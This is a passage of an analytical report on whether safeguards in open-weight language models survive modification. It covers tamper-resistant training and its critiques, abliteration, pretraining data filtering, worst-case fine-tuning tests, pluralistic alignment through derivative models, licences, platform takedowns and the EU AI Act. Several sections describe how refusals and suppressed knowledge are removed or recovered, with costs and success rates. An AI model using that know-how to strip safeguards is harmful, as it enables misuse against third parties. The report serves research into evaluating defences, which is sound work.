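The best-known early attempt rehearses the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a Llama 3 model in which they had already suppressed some hazardous knowledge. In each of 750 rounds they simulated short retraining runs by an attacker, measured what those runs recovered, and adjusted the model so that similar runs would recover less. The training minimised

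total loss = a × (what the simulated attacker recovers) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

For biosecurity, a was set to 4 and b to 1. Raising a makes the model more resistant to modification but puts its ordinary abilities at greater risk.

They tested the result with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that stands in for the truly dangerous kind. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Biosecurity score before retraining | Average score after retraining | Score on other subjects before retraining |
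|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Best of the earlier defences | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| Tamper-resistant version | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The method was much less effective at protecting refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama.

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed that the main result was fragile. They repeated three of the original attacks on the published model five times each, with some random variation between runs. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, which matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

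The critique also found that the model still had the knowledge. Retraining on text that left out the hazardous material brought much of that knowledge back. Even without any retraining, an earlier version of the model scored near 25% on the standard test but above 45% when the researchers changed the format of the questions.

The defence also badly damaged the model. It often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also answered harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original Llama did.

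According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa's team first claimed that their safeguard resisted 5,000 steps of retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In the current version of their paper, they claim hundreds. Tamirisa's team did report that one common type of fine-tuning defeated the safeguard, but it made up only 2 of the 28 attacks in the version Qi's team examined, so it barely affected the average.

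#### The same defences in 2026

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general ability. An automatic judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly they helped. Every model scored above 0.74 after tampering.

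Tamper-resistant training lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model got about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps of training and 2% harmful examples. One of them, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither of the defences that the team tuned this way kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength retraining. These methods may therefore protect better against a few harmful examples that end up in training data by accident than against someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

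*Gradient Immunity* (2026), another recent proposal, has a narrower aim. The developer would lock a small part of the model that matters for safety and leave the rest open to retraining. The paper doesn't consider attackers who bypass or replace the locked part, because it assumes that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true for most customers, but the assumption leaves out the people a government would worry about most. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it, so resistance to retraining addresses only part of the problem.

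### Spreading refusal through the model

Abliteration targets a small part of a model's internal activity. If refusal depended on more of that activity, or extended through more of the answer, a small edit should remove less of the refusal behavior.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several attempts to build safeguards that survive modification. One trains models to give extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many words. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. Another trains a model to refuse while researchers disrupt the activity that normally controls refusal. This cut the success of attacks by about 95%.

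These effects are large, but each defence targets a particular kind of edit and may not protect against others. In a study that Young cites, abliteration still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defences designed to resist retraining, compared with 99% against a model with no such defence. Young's own comparison of older and newer models, published in November 2026, found that newer releases are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal.

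### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of material its developer leaves out of the training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They searched the training text for terms linked to hazardous biology, and their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

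The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best defences added after pretraining, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those defences. Teaching models false biology added no clear protection.

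The retraining was cheap in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. Good training text is harder to get. The test questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take to build an effective dataset.

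Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. A defence added after pretraining made the filtered models much worse at using such text. But no defence in the study held up when someone both retrained the model and gave it dangerous text.

Filters also discard a lot of harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of its target, but 56% of what it removed was harmless. The paper instead explores confining the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release.

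#### Finer filters and active suppression

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from training data. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing a standard method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their pretraining, so the protection may be weaker in models hundreds of times bigger.

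*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. While a model learns from the filtered text, the method regularly trains it to predict some of the removed documents less well. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, retraining needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions of such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Suppression also made the largest model slightly worse at biology than filtering alone did.

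But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of twenty books, and only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every safeguard in the study failed within the test's budget.

The filtered model's safeguard failed after 100,000 tokens here, while O'Brien's models resisted 300 million. The two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, but answering O'Brien's questions requires particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject, so more of it probably gets past a filter. Model size may matter too, but nobody has run both tests on the same model.

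### Testing what happens when the safeguards fail

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and measured what that person could then do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The imagined attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained away almost all refusals, then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

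In biology, the retrained model beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and without hints it completed none of the exercises on simulated networks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model was also below that level.

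The study is useful because it doesn't assume that the safeguards will hold. But its findings are only reliable if the researchers got as much out of the model as an attacker could, and Wallace and colleagues name several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets used in pretraining, with no visible effect. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't cut this way. Half of a large body of text is probably still enough to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien's team did.

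A finding that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous applies only to that model. The same finding would not hold for GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Wallace and colleagues also warn that successive releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed. By November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) described testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release.

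### How to read a claim of durability

Qi and colleagues point to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model's safeguards survive modification should likewise specify the attacker, the cost and the time, and say who did the testing.

| Safeguard | Attack it faced | How long it held | Who tested it |
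|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | Retraining, usually for 500 steps | Through most of the original tests; others broke it within 1,000 steps | Its makers, then two other teams |
| Filtered biology text | Retraining on 300 million tokens, with about $200 of computing | 10,000 steps, the longest test | Its makers |
| Filtering with suppression | Retraining on medical text | 2.09 million tokens | Its makers |

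The last column matters most. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at most. The filtering results are more believable than most because there is a clear reason for them to hold, but they still need equally severe outside tests.

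The number of training steps can also be a misleading measure of how hard an attack is. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run several thousand, so going from hundreds of steps to thousands may take an attacker only a few more hours. Money, expert time and hard-to-find data are better measures.

Results also depend on the test. On the standard biology test that O'Brien's team started from, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Evaluators should also judge a safeguard by its worst result and report the damage to ordinary abilities alongside it.

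#### Casual users and determined groups

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the greater concern. A modest obstacle won't stop those attackers, though it may stop the less skilled or less motivated users.

Even a modest obstacle to modification is less useful when a model's weights are open, because only one person has to overcome it and publish the modified model. Many accounts already publish such models, so a refusal that costs $200 to remove, or even $20,000, would probably protect a popular model only briefly. Raising the cost helps more when few people want the modified model and nobody is likely to publish it, which is more plausible for expertise in dangerous viruses than for a chatbot that will write anything.

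Durable safeguards would also help people who don't want to remove them. Someone who fine-tunes a model on Portuguese conversations could keep its refusals without testing for their loss. Results against the weaker attacks in *TamperBench* suggest this goal is realistic, though Booster's poor result on Llama shows that it doesn't yet work reliably.

### What a lock would do to values

In tamper-resistant training, the developer chooses which behaviour later training should be unable to change, and that behaviour need not concern weapons. If DeepSeek had used a working version of the method to protect R1's answers about Taiwan and 1989, Perplexity's fine-tuning on 40,000 examples might have had no effect. A method that stops a criminal from removing a refusal would also stop a Taiwanese company from removing Beijing's position, because it blocks changes to the protected behaviour whether they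 are misuse or correction.

Even well-meaning developers may not notice a bias in the behaviour they protect, and a lock could then make it permanent. The lock could also affect neighbouring subjects, as when tamper-resistant training ruined a model's answers about basic biology. Locking only a small part of a model, as *Gradient Immunity* proposes, should leave more room for adaptation, but the developer still decides what goes in that part.

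Few people would object to a lasting safeguard that stopped a model from helping with a biological weapon, but many would object to one that stopped a novelist from using the model to write a murderer, or a religious group from changing its advice on marriage. This conflict is mostly hypothetical because current methods can't reliably lock in refusals or stances, but it would become real as soon as one could.

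Filtering a narrow body of knowledge out of the training data still lets people change most other things about a model. A model that knows little about enhancing viruses can still learn a new language, adopt different politics or stop refusing other requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity or following a set of principles. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a developer can't use filtering to lock in a political outlook. The experiments in which a few hundred examples changed a model's politics also suggest this.

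Filtering can still serve censorship when the removed knowledge is political. If a developer removed every account of the 1989 crackdown before pretraining, abliteration would stop the model from refusing to discuss it but would not restore the missing facts. Modifiers would have to train the model on that history, or users would have to supply documents. The main weakness of filtering as a defence, that users can supply the missing text, would let them get around the censorship. It would also let a legitimate virologist use a filtered model, though less conveniently.

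How far filtering avoids the conflict therefore depends on what the developer removes, which outsiders usually can't check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered harmful text from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filter worked. O'Brien's team published its filtering code but withheld the removed documents, so others can see what it targeted without getting the dangerous text.

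## Whether many derivatives add up to pluralistic alignment

People who object to a developer locking a model's values usually want others to be free to change them. Some go further and argue that having many altered models is good, because a Catholic and a libertarian can each use one that suits them. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people with differing values, rather than reflect an average view or one developer's. Whether thousands of derivatives achieve this depends on what a pluralistic system would have to do.

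### Range, steering and proportion

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give three definitions, which much later work adopts.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton pluralistic if it sets out all the reasonable views on a question in a single answer. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. For example, if a user asked whether the state should allow assisted dying, the model would give the main positions and the reasons for each. If the developer defines "reasonable" badly, the model will present a false balance between views.

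Steerable pluralism means that a user can name a perspective and get an answer that faithfully reflects it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can change its answer in response to the instruction and still misrepresent the view. A model can also reach the right answers in the wrong way. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow organisations' decision policies and found that, in one field, some models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended process.

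Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a population does, so an answer given by 30% of people should appear 30% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, since each user would in effect hear from a random citizen. Post-training tends to make models worse at it. Sorensen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.33 between the pretrained Gemma's answers and those of Japanese survey respondents, and 0.51 for the official chat version, where 0 means identical answers. Ziaei's later results agree with this finding.

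All three definitions apply to a single model or system. A collection of separate derivatives comes closest to steerable pluralism, because users can choose a model with the outlook they want, even if none of the models can be steered. It doesn't provide Overton pluralism, because someone who uses only a conservative version of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, gets one side of each question and may see a narrower range of views than the original would have offered. The collection could match the proportions of views in a population only by coincidence, since the people who publish models aren't a representative sample of any population.

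### Joining community models together

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), however, describes a way to combine derivatives into one system. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of an open-weight Mistral model, each on news or social-media text with a left, centre or right leaning. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways.

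| Aim | What the larger model does with the comments |
|---|---|
| A range of views | Summarises them all in one answer |
| A chosen view | Picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers from it |
| A population's proportions | Works out its answer probabilities separately for each comment, then averages them using a weight for each community |

The weights in the last method matter a great deal. Suppose the larger model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, 0.4 or 0.1, depending on which of three communities' comments it has read. If those communities make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the combined probability is

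0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

Equal weights would give 0.47. Whoever runs the system has to decide which population it represents.

The design brought models' answers 14.9% closer to national survey results on average. The gain was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), probably because the community models were trained mostly on American and other Western text. When the researchers added a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the answers moved 6.7% closer to those of Nigerians and Kenyans and matched other countries about as well as before. The main attraction of a modular design is that a neglected community can add its own model without anyone retraining the rest.

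The larger model still has a lot of control over the result. Only 51.2% of the community models' comments showed up in its final answers, and about a third of the sentences in those answers did not come from any comment. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that a hateful group could contribute a model. They want whoever uses the system to check for malicious community models, which in effect gives that person a veto.

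*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present a range of views by itself. A single model is simpler to run, but no community would have its own part of the system to revise or withdraw.

### The argument for leaving values to communities

Few derivatives are part of any such system, so the usual argument for them is about who gets to decide. It has four steps:

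1. Reasonable communities disagree about how a model should behave.
2. No developer is entitled to settle that disagreement for everyone.
3. Open weights let each community decide for itself.
4. Open weights therefore serve pluralism.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, make a political case for letting communities control alignment for particular uses. They argue that alignment lets a company choose which of the many outlooks in the training text its model repeats and which it suppresses. Companies that are already powerful can therefore spread their own views as if they were neutral.

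In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) begin by asking what helps people live well. They argue that any central answer becomes paternalistic, because communities don't reliably come to agree on the question. They imagine a market in which a parent buys a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity and groups are free to "fork and exit". They expect most of the experimentation to happen on open-weight models. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so people inside the large developers are also making this case.

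The idea is also common in debates about releasing weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) puts distributing decision-making power first in its list of benefits.

But the best defenders of the four-step argument make weaker claims. Peter and Devlin write that open weights only "partly" make it possible to adapt models to communities. Laukkonen and colleagues also want a variety of base models, independent auditors and ways to settle disputes.

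### Disagreement inside communities

There is good evidence that people disagree, but much of the disagreement is within communities. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. When several people rated the same answer, their scores differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings differed by 5.0 percentage points on emotional awareness, and models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points on toxicity.

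People in the same group often disagreed too. When rating toxicity, liberals had an agreement score of 0.39 and conservatives 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. A "conservative model" would therefore misrepresent many conservatives. Training on every rating, including dissenting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict.

Letting communities choose a model's values therefore raises the question of who speaks for each community. A church's model could reflect the values of its bishop, its congregation or the one member who knows how to fine-tune. Peter and Devlin reply that a dissenting faction can make its own version, and give the example of bankers who split off as "bankers for Bitcoin". They acknowledge that many communities lack the money, time or expertise to train even an adapter.

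They also warn against combining adapters to represent people who belong to several groups. An "elderly" adapter combined with a "working class" one might not represent elderly working-class people, and it would give the developer an excuse never to consult them.

### Who is entitled to decide

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines why a developer might lack the right to settle these questions. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove that one set is correct, so a developer can't justify its choices by showing that they are right. Supporters of democratic alignment want to justify such choices politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

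Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about whether this works. They think the most promising objection to letting experts decide is that it coerces people. For this objection to succeed, its supporters have to show that a model's values can coerce its users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic process would fix it, and that experts could not.

It is hard to call someone coerced by a model if they can easily switch to another. The objection that developers coerce users is therefore strongest when one or two models dominate, and open weights weaken it by making alternatives available.

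The modifier who made Heron-Free has no better claim to decide for other people than Heron's company does. She consulted nobody, so if everyone affected should have a say, she fails that test too. She has fewer users, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't mean anyone agreed to her choices.

### What communities can do in practice

A short training run on a few hundred examples can be enough to change a model's stances, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle. A community still has to agree on what it wants, write good examples, test the result and repeat the work when a better base model comes out. Peter and Devlin suggest universities or public funds could provide the tools.

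So far, open weights have given the power to change a model's values mostly to people with technical skills. The value-changing derivatives that researchers have counted are uncensored models rather than models that reflect a particular community's outlook. A few redistributors decide which of these derivatives are easy to run. Many regional models fit local opinion poorly, and a derivative keeps most of the defaults its maker didn't think to change.

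A community that can't train its own model has to describe itself to a general one. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well this works for 6,919 Reddit communities. It gave 17 models a description of a community and asked which of several comments, usually about four, its members would prefer. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing, and accuracy was lower for smaller communities. The study inferred preferences from votes on comments, and people also upvote jokes, so the scores may understate how well the models understand a community's values. Even so, general models seem to work worst for small communities, which are also the least able to train their own.

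### Leaving a model or having a say in it

Economists and political scientists distinguish between exit, which means leaving an organisation, and voice, which means trying to change it from within. Open weights mainly offer exit. That is valuable to an adult choosing a personal assistant, but much less so to an employee or a pupil whose model is chosen by someone else. Exit also does little for the people who stay. If everyone who dislikes Heron's advice moves to a derivative, Heron's company may hear fewer complaints.

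Developers have tried to involve the public in shaping models' values, with modest results. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to draft principles and then trained a model on those principles. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, this model was less biased than the comparison model on several social measures and did as well on benchmarks. But Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its published rules for models, but rejected some of the respondents' proposals as too risky.

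In discussing Anthropic's experiment, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the problem that even a company that adopted every public proposal would be imposing the result on people who had voted against it. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) notes that two developers could collect consistent preferences and still produce different models because they used different voting rules. Developers did not disclose their voting rules at the time.

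Whether exit or voice matters more depends on what the model is for. Peter and Devlin compare a chatbot that advises voters with a model that plays characters in a video game. For the election, they want a shared chatbot under public oversight that presents the range of views, because voters might hear only from their own side if each party ran its own. For the game, they prefer separate derivatives, with each community training an adapter that portrays it, licensing it to studios and withdrawing it if a story is insulting.

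### A school, a clinic and a fraudster

Being able to leave a model or vote as a user doesn't help people who never use it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes the people who build, sell or use an AI system from the people it affects, and expects the most serious misalignment where these are different people. Three imaginary customers for a modified Heron illustrate this problem.

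A religious school wants a model that teaches its faith's view of marriage. Outsiders may dislike this, but it does not harm them, and a secular school can choose a different model. The pupils are a harder case because their parents and the school chose for them. If a pupil reported abuse at home and the model advised only obedience, it would harm someone who had no way to leave. People disagree more about what the model should say to a gay pupil. The school would call its answer part of a religious upbringing, while critics would say that the child has an independent interest in hearing other views. The homeschooling package raises the same problem because a parent buys it for the child to use.

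A harm-reduction clinic helps people who take drugs reduce the danger, without requiring them to stop. Heron refuses most questions about drugs, and the clinic wants frank answers. Its patients chose to come and bear most of the risk, so someone who believes in abstinence may legitimately disagree with the clinic but has no obvious right to overrule it. Opponents could reply that such advice encourages drug use, which harms families and neighbours. Evidence could narrow this dispute, since it is partly factual.

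Publishing the clinic's model would also affect other people, since a teenager could then run it at home with no nurse present.

A fraudster might want a model to write messages that impersonate a bank and persuade pensioners to hand over their savings. All the harm falls on people who never chose the model, and the fraud works only if they don't know what is happening. Pluralism doesn't justify this, because the fraudster isn't asking anyone to respect a different idea of a good life. But a bank might want the same messages to train its staff, so the model's output alone doesn't show whether the purpose is legitimate.

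A reasonable test is to ask who would be harmed and whether they could have refused. This easily settles the fraud case and most of the school's requests. It works less well when many people are each harmed slightly or when the harm depends on what other people do, as when a group that sincerely distrusts vaccines wants a model to write persuasive articles against them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need to bar some perspectives, such as hate speech, but acknowledge that the choice could be subjective or arbitrary. Peter and Devlin add that if every community's morals count as equally valid, a community can defend oppression as part of its culture.

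### Shared limits and local choice

Someone has to draw that line, and whoever does so exercises some of the authority that the argument denied to developers. Supporters of decentralisation can fairly reply that a central default has the same faults. Heron's company didn't consult the pupils, the patients or the pensioners either, and if nobody could modify the model, users who disliked its rules would have fewer alternatives. LaCroix's work also supports them, since it predicts that alignment gets harder as a model serves more kinds of people in more settings. A model for one clinic should therefore be easier to align than a model for everyone.

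This reply is convincing about users but weaker about third parties, because nobody can recall copies of a harmful derivative. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. A fraudster could write convincing messages without Heron, so the added harm may be small. The paper found weak evidence of added risk for several kinds of misuse, but it dates from March 2024, long before open-weight models were as capable of cyberattacks as GLM-5.3 is.

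The best reply is that shared limits can coexist with local choice. Laukkonen and colleagues think that central rules may work for preventing harm but not for defining a good life. They admit that not every culture accepts even physical safety as a priority, but people still agree far more about fraud than about marriage. Steingrüber and Baum describe mixed arrangements in which experts decide some kinds of cases and the public decides others, or experts can veto particular considerations. For Heron, everyone would share the rule against fraud, clinics could decide how to discuss drugs with patients, and the school could teach its own view of marriage. People would still argue about which cases belong under the shared rules, but that decision is much narrower than choosing all of a model's values.

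Enforcement is difficult because anyone can remove a limit that a developer has trained into open weights. Peter and Devlin suggest that game studios may need to moderate what their characters say. This would put the limit in the product, so it would apply however a community had changed its adapter. A school or clinic that used a hosted service could accept a similar arrangement, but a fraudster can avoid it by running the model on his own computer.

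## What licences, hosting platforms and laws can reach

Fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster uses, but the police have to catch him, and running a model on his own computer leaves no record with anyone else. The people and companies that release or host models are easier to find. Developers attach licences to their models, platforms set rules for uploads, and governments can act against companies with offices or customers in their territory. Most of these rules cover dangerous uses or paperwork, and hardly any cover a derivative's opinions.

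### Licences

A developer's licence applies to anyone who downloads the model and often requires them to pass certain terms on. Licences differ a good deal between the main model families.

| Model | Limits on use | What the publisher of a derivative must do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | A list of banned uses, including weapons and fraud; companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | Include the agreement and begin the model's name with "Llama" |
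| Google's Gemma, under its original licence | A list of banned uses, including sexually explicit content | Include the agreement and pass on its restrictions |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, plus a short policy that requires users to obey the law | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| DeepSeek's R1 | None (MIT licence) | Keep the copyright notice |

None of these terms stops a modifier from changing what a model says about immigration or Taiwan. Perplexity broke none of DeepSeek's rules when it made R1 1776, and Venice's Dolphin is built on a model that Mistral released under Apache 2.0. Meta's terms are stricter than most developers'. Its use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids removing safety measures, so abliterating that model breaks the policy, however the result is used.

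Developers disclose little about how they respond to breaches of their use policies. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that ten leading developers all published what they ban. Only three disclosed how they enforce their bans, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Some of those companies serve closed models, where they can enforce a ban simply by closing an account.

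No developer is publicly known to have sued the maker of a derivative over a use restriction. Such a case would be difficult because many makers use pseudonyms, lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, and a developer can't see what people do with a copy at home. Licence labels also often change between a model and its derivatives, so someone who breaks a term may never have seen it.

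Licences work better on publicly known organisations with legal departments. Nanda's developers, for example, followed Meta's naming rule. The name shows users where the model came from but doesn't affect its values.

### Hugging Face and the GLM-5.3 takedown

A platform can delete a file without going to court. Hugging Face bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to a copy of its policy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

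According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the platform can make a model less visible, make it private, or require users to accept conditions before they download it. It can also remove content or suspend the account, and the uploader can then complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body. Before publishing a model, uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that it could generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material.

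In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". The account behind it, Audnai, kept several similar models online. Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the account, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Audnai claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account's GLM-5.3 derivative, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was still available in November. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

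Hugging Face may have acted because of the model's name, since its policy concerns what content is designed to do. Abliteration removes refusals of every kind, so a general uncensored model isn't obviously designed for attacks. But an uploader could then satisfy the policy by choosing a less suggestive name, without changing the weights. And if the name was the reason, Hugging Face applied its rule unevenly, because the other account advertised the same purpose. Alternatively, it may have received a complaint about only one of the models.

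GitHub, the code-sharing site, states more openly how it judges such cases. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, it bans AI projects meant to produce certain kinds of abusive or extremist material, and it considers how a project is configured and marketed. It gives security tools more freedom. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, it allows material that both attackers and defenders can use, because publishing it helps security researchers, but it may restrict a particular item in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

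That approach protects legitimate research well, but it suits ordinary software better than a powerful model, because a company can often fix the flaw that a published exploit uses. By the time anyone had shown widespread abuse of an abliterated GLM-5.3, many people would already have copies, and no single fix would make the model harmless.

#### Bans that move models elsewhere

Hugging Face has also left up material that clearly broke its rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of image models on the platform designed to make pornographic pictures of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy forbids. The purpose of these models is clear, unlike that of a general uncensored model, so deciding where to draw the line isn't the platform's only difficulty. It has so many models to check that it probably relies heavily on complaints.

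A ban on one platform can also lead users to move the banned models to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and uploaded the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them. Those users were unusually well organised, so less popular models might not survive a ban.

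#### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to "every model builder" and that users wouldn't need Nvidia chips to build or run models through it. Nvidia has published more than 500 models there and is the largest contributor of open models and data.

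The promise covers competition between developers and chip makers. Huang did not explain how Nvidia would treat uncensored models. Hugging Face could stay open to every company and still remove far more of its users' derivatives, or it could become more permissive. Either way, Nvidia would set the rules for its competitors' models and for altered copies of its own, on the site where most people look for both.

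### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and releases it in Europe under its own name. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and follow copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

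Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, a person who modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a common estimate is

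training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training Heron | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| The one-third threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning it | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

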